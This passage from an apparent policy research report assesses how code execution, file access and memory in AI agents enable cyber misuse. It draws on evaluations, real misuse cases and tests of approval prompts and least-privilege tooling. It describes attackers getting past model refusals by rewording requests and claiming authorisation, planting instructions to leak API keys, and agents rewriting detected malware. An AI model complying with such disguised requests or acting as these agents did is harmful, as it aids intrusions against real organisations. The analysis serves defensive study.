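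A limit on total tokens is harder to get around within one run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. In software and security work, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A limit of 10 million per task would have blocked that attack while still allowing many ordinary jobs, including most of the joinery firm's.

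Such a limit loses its effect as models improve. AISI's shorter security tasks include six that would take an expert at least eight hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. A provider would have to keep lowering the limit to block the same attack, and this would affect honest users with long jobs first. A hostile user could also get around the limit by saving the agent's notes and starting another run, unless it applied to the whole account.

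Cost is not much of an obstacle. AISI paid about $10 on average, and never more than $60, for a run limited to 50 million tokens. The cost per success is a more useful figure, and it equals the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50. For about half of the Intercode tasks in the joint exercise, some of the ten attempts succeeded and others failed, so a single attempt would have understated what a persistent user could do.

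### Exercises on whole networks

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker has to move from computer to computer. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished a range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with that success rate has about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finishing at least once in five tries.

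The ranges leave out much that would make an attack harder. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is watching or responding, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The 3 in 10 success rate therefore applies to the later part of an attack on an undefended company, and it would probably be lower against a company with a competent security team.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against some of these difficulties. It includes 15 real web applications with 110 known flaws, and eight simulated company networks with 156 computers. In the web tasks, the agent has to find the flaws from outside. Some of the networks contain security software and decoy computers that reveal an intruder. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 working in Codex, solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks. The systems often missed hidden parts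 of an application, set off decoys and gave different results from one run to the next.

GPT-5.5's success rate on web tasks doubled to 33.0 per cent when the prompt told the agent where to look and what kind of flaw to expect. On the network tasks, hints that included the layout of the network raised its success rate to 46.3 per cent. Both increases look larger than the change from removing a tool in the joint exercise, although the models and tasks were different. They suggest that file access can make an attacker more capable because of what the files contain. An outsider who hijacks an assistant with access to a company's technical documents may find such hints in them.

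Liu and colleagues limited each run by the number of steps instead of tokens, so their results cannot be plotted on AISI's curves. The scores also measure different things, since GPT-5.5's 31.7 per cent is the share of separate tasks it completed, while its 3 in 10 on The Last Ones is the share of attempts that completed the whole attack.

The substitution objection, that a skilled user can carry out a text-only model's instructions by hand, is probably weaker for long runs. In the joint exercise, a successful run under normal conditions took an average of 28 messages, which a patient person could relay by copying commands and results. Irregular's longer tests allowed 1,000 turns, which few people would relay by hand. Withholding tools should therefore hinder a hostile user more on a long attack than on a short one, unless the user can build a harness or download a model and run it with any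 tools.

Downloadable (open-weight) models were already fairly capable by mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with the leading commercial models. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.6. AISI judged the best open-weight models to be four to seven months behind. With that lag, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

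### How long a task agents can complete

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, in skilled human time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. Evaluators time people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that can be written as:

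chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If k were 1, which is an invented value, GPT-5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 34 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long the agent works, since the agent is usually several times faster than a person.

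In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An update in November added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the update, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original results had shown horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. AISI's results from spring 2026 may therefore understate what the newest models can do, although its security tasks differ from METR's.

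The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's horizon could then be anywhere from about one hour to a little over five. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

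METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic checks. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in that time. In the November update, agents did worse on work that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. An agent that can manage a long programming task may still be poor at choosing which firms to defraud or answering a suspicious supplier.

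### People working with an agent

Time-horizon and cyber-range tests measure agents working alone with their tools always on. To estimate how much giving a person these tools adds to their ability, evaluators would need to randomly assign people to an agent or a text-only assistant, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The results for unskilled people would matter most, because the tools can supply the skill they lack.

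METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours of their own work, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared a newer model with an older one in legitimate research, so a provider could not use it to estimate how much less a fraudster would achieve without code execution.

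For this reason, the fivefold increase in completion in the threat model's invented example is still a guess. Case reports, such as the one on a novice intruder in 2026, can show what an unskilled person did with an agent, but not what the same person would have managed with text alone.

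## Case reports: what misusers did with the access they had

Most of what outsiders know about how criminals use agents comes from reports of real misuse, because researchers cannot randomly assign criminals to an agent or a text-only assistant. Many of these reports come from AI companies, which can read the prompts on their own services but see little of what happens elsewhere. Victims know what they lost but may never learn which model the attacker used. Occasionally a criminal leaves an agent's session logs on somebody else's computer, and whoever finds them can read the requests, tool calls and results together.

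### Extortion through a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their files and threaten to publish them. Anthropic counted at least 17 possible victims in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Code execution mattered most. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through the victims' networks. When security software detected a malicious program, the agent wrote a new version. In the threat model, a fraudster with a text-only model might give up at the first error message, but this agent kept working past such obstacles.

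File access made the stolen material more useful. The agent sorted thousands of personal records, including medical and financial ones, and studied the victims' finances to suggest how much each could pay. It also wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although the report's summary says some demands exceeded $500,000. A demand based on a victim's cash holdings is harder to dismiss, so this analysis probably made each successful attack more harmful. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

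The criminal also kept an instruction file, which Claude Code reads as background for every session. Programmers normally use this file for project notes. The criminal filled it with preferred methods, priorities for choosing targets and a cover story about testing networks under official support contracts. In PS-Bench, true memories of a user's life made harmful requests look innocent, and the invented job may have had a similar effect here. Turning off the memory feature in Claude's chat product would not have removed the file, because it was an ordinary document on a computer the criminal controlled.

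The criminal set the aim and chose the methods, while the agent made many decisions about how to enter a network and which data to take. It is hard to tell from the report how closely the criminal supervised the agent, because Anthropic illustrates the case with simulated texts instead of the original exchanges. In one simulated summary, the user had disabled confirmations, as one would expect of a hostile account holder. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier, a program that recognises this type of activity, after the agent had already copied data from several victims.

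The same report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Anthropic believes the wages help fund North Korea's weapons programmes. About 61 per cent of the activity was building web pages and interfaces, and 26 per cent was general programming. The workers seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without help. A model can supply much of this help as text, so withholding code execution would probably have slowed them but not stopped them. Refusal training would not have helped much either, because their requests to fix a web page would look the same as anyone else's.

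### The espionage campaign and the 80 to 90 per cent

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

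The attackers built a harness that connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools. Claude Code could run these tools, read the results and decide what to try next. People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's estimate, stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

Anthropic also estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Many accounts of AI and hacking have since repeated this figure, but they differ on what it measures. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) applies it to the whole intrusion, while AI CERTs, a certification company, describes it as a share of tactical steps. The difference matters because some steps are more important than others. If an agent makes 1,000 routine scans and a person makes five decisions, the agent has taken more than 99 per cent of the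 steps, but the operation may still depend on the person's decisions.

AI CERTs adds that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Claude may therefore have done a smaller share of the useful work than of the total activity.

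Even an exact figure would show only how the group divided the work, not how much the agent helped. A state-sponsored group can hire skilled people, and the security tools were available to anyone. Without the agent, the group might have attacked fewer organisations or taken longer, but the report cannot show how many of the successful intrusions would have failed.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study of banned accounts, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared this group with other misusers. The group used 30 recognised attack techniques. The median account used 16, and several accounts that Anthropic rated as low risk used more than 30. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out because its harness linked the techniques together and let the agent choose between them. The group had built that harness itself, which supports the substitution objection in one respect.

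### A novice with somebody else's agent

The bookkeeper's fraudster is more like an intruder whose logs came to light in 2026. OALABS, the security research group that originally investigated the case, describes it in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. A server's owner discovered that someone was using it to attack others, and downloaded the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine. OALABS recovered more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the folder, along with evidence that the intruder had breached at least 14 companies.

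The intruder described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) often gave the agent only a vague instruction. The agent then looked for exposed services, identified weaknesses, wrote and ran programs to exploit them, and collected data. The investigators say it supplied much of the structure and technical skill he seemed to lack. He was also careless, asking Claude to improve a CV that contained his full name and later revealing his home internet address. The investigators believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

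He himself set the direction and reworded requests when the provider blocked them. He also had to turn the stolen data into money, and the agents helped less with that. They estimated what the data was worth and, after some resistance, listed ways to profit from it. The logs contain no evidence that he earned anything. The case supports the idea that code execution can replace missing skill in breaking into a network, but the rest of the crime may need abilities that the agents did not supply.

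The providers' safeguards rarely blocked the intruder. Claude's logs recorded nine policy violations and Codex's only one, mostly when he asked about making money from stolen data. Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions don't give a refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and some of his, such as the one about the CV, were harmless. He got around most of the blocks by rewording his request and insisting that the work was authorised. The server's owner, rather than Anthropic or OpenAI, exposed him.

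The intruder was also not the account holder. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. Someone compromised the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the intruder or his associates copied the whole server to a machine they controlled. The folder holding this copy also contained other stolen copies. A check on the developer's identity and purpose would have found nothing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues had described the same weakness in their hypothetical allowlist, which failed because attackers could break into approved accounts.

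OALABS identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old when it published its report. It thinks the intruder could probably have done the same with a less restrictive model such as Kimi, which anyone can download. If so, withholding tools from Claude's users would only have inconvenienced him. Nobody has tested whether he had the skill to set up Kimi with a suitable harness, and his habit of copying other people's finished installations suggests he may have preferred not to do the setup himself.

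### How much skill still matters

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, drew its conclusions in August 2026 from a larger set of recovered files. These were prompt histories and instruction files that criminals had left on computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found that novices could build malicious tools that worked to some extent, but that what users achieved depended largely on the skill they already had.

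One user with little programming knowledge had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic, after describing it as a test of their own equipment. The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. The model objected more and more as the purpose became obvious, but it had already supplied the basic tool. The user then had to argue with the model over each later repair. The model's refusals limited how far the tool developed, but an earlier refusal would have been more useful.

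Another user, who understood the email business but not software, built a bulk-email system for tens of millions of addresses. The user often described only the desired result, and the agent inspected the live server, chose a solution and made the changes. The system never worked properly. Its messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, its statistics contradicted one another, and the agent spent much of its time repairing faults it had introduced. The chance of completion in the earlier expression had risen, but this did not ensure that a completed system would work well.

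A third operator, probably a French speaker, had a pipeline for stealing passwords and source code from vulnerable web servers. The operator gave the agent a file of standing instructions on how thoroughly to work and how to record its results. The operator also approved 121 kinds of command in advance in a permission file, so the agent could run with few interruptions. One folder alone held 3,048 stolen source files.

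Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, because AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. Talos agrees that agents help novices, but not that an agent makes a novice nearly as dangerous as an expert.

Each organisation's way of finding cases favours its own conclusion. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical misuse. Talos studied people who had accidentally left their files exposed, and they may be clumsier than average. Anthropic's evidence also gives some support to Talos's conclusion. In one of Anthropic's most advanced cases, two of the operators were computing students at a Chinese university, one of whom had interned at a security company. They were inexperienced compared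 with a state's best hackers, but much more capable than the joinery firm's fraudster is likely to be.

Talos also found that unverified claims of permission were often enough to get a model to comply. In one case, an actor gave up on a model that refused and completed the task with an uncensored one. Yet Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the study mostly used closed models, which are available only through their providers. Free alternatives existed, so the commercial products were presumably better or easier to use. This is some evidence that restricting these products would hinder misuse, though the effect would be smaller because hackers could switch to other models.

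### Campaigns that lasted for weeks or months

Anthropic's September report covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table describes four of the cyber operations.

| Operators | Reach | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations | Ran phishing systems, organised stolen data and rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Chose the targets and adjusted the workflows |
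| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Took data on about 200 customers of one software company, among other thefts | Did nearly all the work in that theft | Set general goals and demanded payment |
| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | Targeted about 50 organisations | Looked for software flaws, surveyed networks and collected documents unattended | Built the system and took part in intrusions |
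| One French-speaking activist | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets | Surveyed targets, reviewed code and built tools | Chose political targets and published stolen data |

Anthropic says that in every case it disrupted the activity and strengthened its safeguards, and that it passed intelligence to the authorities and other companies where appropriate. By then, several groups had already taken a large amount of data. The espionage group copied more than 300,000 national identity records from one government authority. The activist extracted about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a site where anyone could search for people linked to the targeted movement.

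The Hunan group is the clearest example of misusers relying on persistent memory for a long plan. It saved target lists, stolen passwords, progress and standing instructions, so each session could start where an earlier one had stopped. Its searches for software flaws added to a growing store of project notes, and one search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Thirteen agents collected documents on a schedule while their owners were away. The threat model described this route, in which notes carry a plan between sessions. However, the group built the store itself, so a provider could not have removed it by switching off a memory setting. Limits on file access or the total length of runs would have targeted this method more directly.

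One affiliate of ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic attributes such speeds to agents that can study an unfamiliar system, write a program for it and keep trying. That is plausible, but skilled intruders also moved quickly before they had agents, and the report doesn't include how long the same people took without them.

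More independence for the agent did not always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. People also kept the decisions they cared about most, such as whom to attack and how to make money. The agents mainly reduced the effort each attempt took, which would allow criminals to attack firms that were previously not worth attacking, which could include a small joinery firm.

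Stored instructions were just as useful for propaganda. In the nine influence operations Anthropic describes, some files of political guidance were reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The files kept the messages consistent, so the people writing the content did not need to coordinate or even know one another.

These operations often produced a lot of text but had little effect. One commercial network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on roughly 70 fake news sites. Most drew little visible response from real readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another elaborate campaign, which used generated social media posts to promote a supposed research institute and apparently reached only small audiences. In both cases AI made it easier to produce more material, but the operators still needed people to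 read it. An operation in the Central African Republic reached more people because a radio station broadcast its material every day.

Anthropic found the radio operation only after a tip from outside investigators who had been studying the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The investigators also independently confirmed who was involved. Claude had refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal prevented one of the worst possible results, but the rest of the operation continued until Anthropic removed the account.

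### Stolen keys and borrowed identities

Several groups in the September report used stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model, for at least part of their attacks. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and one group of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider bills the victim for this use, and the attacker's requests arrive mixed with the victim's ordinary traffic.

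Someone who steals a key can attach any harness and tools to the model, whereas someone who hijacks an assistant gets whatever permissions its owner had granted, such as access to the joinery firm's ledger. Removing the assistant's unused permissions would therefore limit what a hijacker could do, but it would do little about a stolen key.

Stolen keys are a more direct problem for schemes that set each customer's permissions. If a provider gives a security company extra capabilities, anyone who steals its key may get them too. Anthropic found criminals looking for such access through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. It reports no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models in this period, and attributes this partly to stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, but it covers only what Anthropic could detect.

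### Outsiders who used the victim's own agent

In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When a programmer installed one, a malicious program searched the computer for passwords and other secrets. It also looked for coding assistants made by Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it prompted the assistant to search for valuable files, with the usual approval requests turned off. The program then published what it had collected on GitHub, under the victim's account. The tampered versions were available for only a few hours. The maintainers of Nx and several security companies reported the attack.

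The attackers wrote the program and chose what to look for, then used the assistant's file access to search for it. They probably didn't need the assistant, because the malicious program was already running with the programmer's permissions and collected many secrets with ordinary code. The assistant offered a modest advantage in that it could recognise a valuable file with an unexpected name, which a fixed list might miss. The clearer lesson is that an approval setting offers little protection when an attacker can start the assistant and choose the setting. A limit enforced outside the programmer's account would have been harder to remove.

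In a case from Anthropic's September report, a Russian-speaking criminal group used prompt injection to steal API keys from an AI company's automated testing system. The system's sandbox contained working keys for several providers, and the system disclosed them after processing material in which the group had planted instructions. The group then used the keys for further attacks and tried similar methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach one failed.

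The sandbox may have protected the computer around it, but not the secrets inside. The thieves would have gotten much less if the testing system had used temporary keys, each limited to a small budget and a single purpose. Like the dishonest supplier in the threat model, the group depended on the victim's system for its access, so of these cases, this one most strongly supports limiting what an honest user's agent can reach.

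The largest theft involving a victim's AI tool took place on 29 October 2026. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), hackers took cryptocurrency worth $6.34 billion from the exchange Binance after months of preparation. After its own investigation, Binance described fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. It said it had since replaced 98 per cent of the affected assets. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026).

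The best description of the AI tool's role comes from Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. On 20 October, nine days before the theft, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal regards this as the only new element of the attack. The others, none of which needed a model, were a fake recruiter, a malicious file, a tampered software package, reused passwords and an overly broad permission to release software.

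Segal's view usefully corrects headlines that credit the theft to AI. Constantin reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This is compatible with Segal's view, since attackers may use a tool they do not need. The excessive release permission also violated the principle of least privilege and had nothing to do with a language model.

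Segal calls Binance the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI. The Nx attackers had used victims' assistants fourteen months earlier, so Binance is new mainly in the size of the theft. Segal's description also doesn't establish how much the tool contributed. If the attackers could have reached the two engineers through stolen passwords, removing the tool's permissions might have delayed them by only a few hours, but those permissions could have been decisive if they gave access that no compromised employee had. The $6.34 billion loss came from the whole operation, so it doesn't measure the harm that the AI tool added.

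### What counts of cases can show

Individual cases show that a kind of misuse is possible, but not how common it is. The study by Guru and colleagues is more useful for judging frequency because it covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100.

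Preparation was the most common activity, with 574 accounts (69 per cent) using Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always including malware. A model can write malware without running code, and a skilled user can then run it. Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude to move between computers inside a network, where an agent that can run commands is much more useful. These accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. High-profile cases such as the extortion campaign are therefore unusual even among the accounts Anthropic studied.

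Such cases may be becoming more common. The share of accounts rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more work inside networks, including by people with little skill, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

About 80 per cent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but accounts that used only the chat product, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. This seems to contradict the idea that code execution adds much risk, because one might expect users of coding tools to score higher if it did.

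The comparison cannot support that conclusion because of how Anthropic built it. The score adds up the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who obtained dangerous malware through chat could score highly without attacking anyone. Anthropic also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably left out chat users who asked for something harmful without success. Finally, chat was not always limited to text, because some users could turn on code execution there from September 2025.

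The 80 per cent figure shows what share of these misusers chose Claude Code, but the rate of misuse also depends on how many honest people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 use a coding agent, and that it bans 800 agent users and 200 others. The rate would be 8 in 1,000 among agent users, 36 times the rate of about 0.2 in 1,000 among the rest. If 800,000 accounts used the agent, the two rates would be the same. Even a large difference between the rates might only mean that people who want to hack prefer coding agents.

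Reports from later in 2026 suggest that agents have become more important, but they do not show by how much. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools, and says in its title that agentic threat activity has crossed a significant threshold. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a shorter article from the same day, describes a shift to autonomous attacks and presents Google's own AI security product as a defence. Anthropic's September report covers seven areas of harm and gives numbers for each operation, but its case studies are a selection, so counting them would not give a rate.

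Most of these organisations have something to gain from how they describe these cases. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they report. An AI company that reports a powerful misuse of its product also advertises what the product can do, though it admits that its safeguards failed. The National (2026) quotes one user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic's claims in September could not be verified.

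That complaint is partly justified, because outsiders cannot read the prompts behind Anthropic's estimates of how much its agents did. But some of the cases have independent support. Microsoft had already published a report in July 2026 on the method that the Russian-speaking espionage group used against hotel guests, and the investigators of Wagner confirmed the radio operation. The logs that OALABS and Talos studied did not come from an AI company, and they support the finding of Anthropic's that matters most here, that criminals let agents run commands on real networks.

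The recovered logs are also a reason to think that many cases go unnoticed. The novice's sessions triggered ten blocks, but the investigation began only because one server owner was alert and saved the evidence. Criminals who are more careful, or who run open-weight models on their own computers, will be counted less often. The published cases are therefore a minimum count of incidents. It is impossible to tell from them whether the missing incidents are worse, since a quiet expert and an unsuccessful amateur can both escape attention.

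It is hardest to establish what each person would have done without the access they were given, because many attackers had other tools and models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that misusers typically combine AI with conventional tools and may use several models at different points. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, published by the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign across six countries in which AI organised the work, but the break-ins depended on conventional scripts, leaked passwords and malware. Without the agent, the operator would still have had all of these, but would have had much more work to do.

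Providers could get closer to an answer with data they already hold. Anthropic could compare how often accounts committed serious misuse before and after it turned on code execution by default for individual plans, and check whether unskilled users accounted for more of it afterwards. The models improved over the same period, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of the setting. Turning on code execution for a random sample of new accounts a few weeks before the others would avoid this problem, and would also show how many honest users miss it when they don't have it.

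## Tests of agents restricted to what a task needs

A provider or employer can limit what an agent may do during each task instead of withholding the agent. How much this helps depends partly on how much unneeded access agents have.

### How much access agents hold

Many agents get their tools from small programs, called servers, that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed the code of 2,562 of these servers from an online marketplace. It found network calls in 1,438 of them (56 per cent), calls that start programs or otherwise control the operating system in 1,237 (48 per cent), and file operations in 613 (24 per cent). Such servers usually run directly on the user's computer, with little isolation from the rest of the system. One plugin for publishing blog posts could start programs and copy files without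 restriction.

These counts measure what the code can do, but not how much of that access is unnecessary. A server that looks up exchange rates, for example, needs the network. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a common kind of access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

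They also cite larger measurements, but these cover people and conventional software. One vendor found that cloud accounts used 1 per cent of their permissions. Another study found that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Agents may also use excess access when they have no reason to. In a test of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases.

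Users often widen an agent's permissions themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had by June 2026 written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

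### Why approval prompts protect little

These users were avoiding the approval requests that Claude Code used to make before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97 per cent.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how closely people pay attention, Anthropic had a research company give coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. People who click quickly may get through more requests, which could explain part of the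 decline. The testers also had less to lose than someone working on their own files.

The habit of approving requests is a likely reason for these results. If the bookkeeper sees 100 requests a day and one in every 1,000 is dangerous, she will be right 99.9 per cent of the time by approving everything, and may go ten days without a mistake. Each extra harmless request strengthens the habit, so asking more often can make her less likely to notice the dangerous one.

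People look more carefully at some approval requests than others. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of the plans for reasons other than safety. Still, a firm would probably get a more careful review by asking the bookkeeper to approve a finished list of payments than by asking about each command.

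Anthropic responded by having another model make most of the approval decisions. This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content of files, so neither the agent's arguments nor the text of a hostile document can influence it directly. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one decides whether to block them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person.

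The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. The classifier did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, missing 17 per cent in the March tests. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

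The full check rarely hindered honest users, blocking only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The fast check alone would have missed fewer of the real cases (6.6 per cent), but it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions, about twenty times as many.

Anthropic also paid an outside company to try prompt injection. With the classifier on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded with all permission checks off, so the models themselves were resisting nearly every attack. Automatic review made a larger difference for a more vulnerable model in the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, followed 19.03 per cent of the injected instructions with full access and 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

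### Showing a risky tool only when the next step needs it

A reviewer judges an action after the agent has chosen it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, instead decide before each step which tools the agent can see. Somebody first has to describe every tool: what must be true before it can run, what it changes, how risky it is, and which facts authorise its use. For example, sending an email requires a confirmed recipient. The software then works as follows:

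1. It compares the current situation with the goal and shows no tools if the agent has finished.
2. It looks for the route to the goal with the lowest score, where score = number of steps + λ × total risk.
3. It selects the tools on that route that can run next.
4. It hides any risky tool that lacks an authorising fact.
5. If no tools remain, it shows one that can establish a missing fact, such as a confirmation step. If there is none, it stops and asks for help.

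Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an action such as a payment or deletion 4. The operator chooses λ, which sets how strongly the software avoids risk. At the default of 2, one payment adds 2 × 4 = 8 to the score, the same as eight extra steps. The software therefore takes a longer route without a payment if it can find one.

Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. They wrote 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authority to use it, and attacked each task with three versions of a hostile instruction. The agent was a simple program that followed the instruction whenever the necessary tool was visible. The table's figures for visible tools and completed work also include 102 ordinary tasks.

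| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Injected calls that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100 | 100 |
| Any that could run now | 1.51 | 75 | 100 |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25 | 100 |
| Needed and authorised, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 100 |
| Needed and authorised, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 89 |

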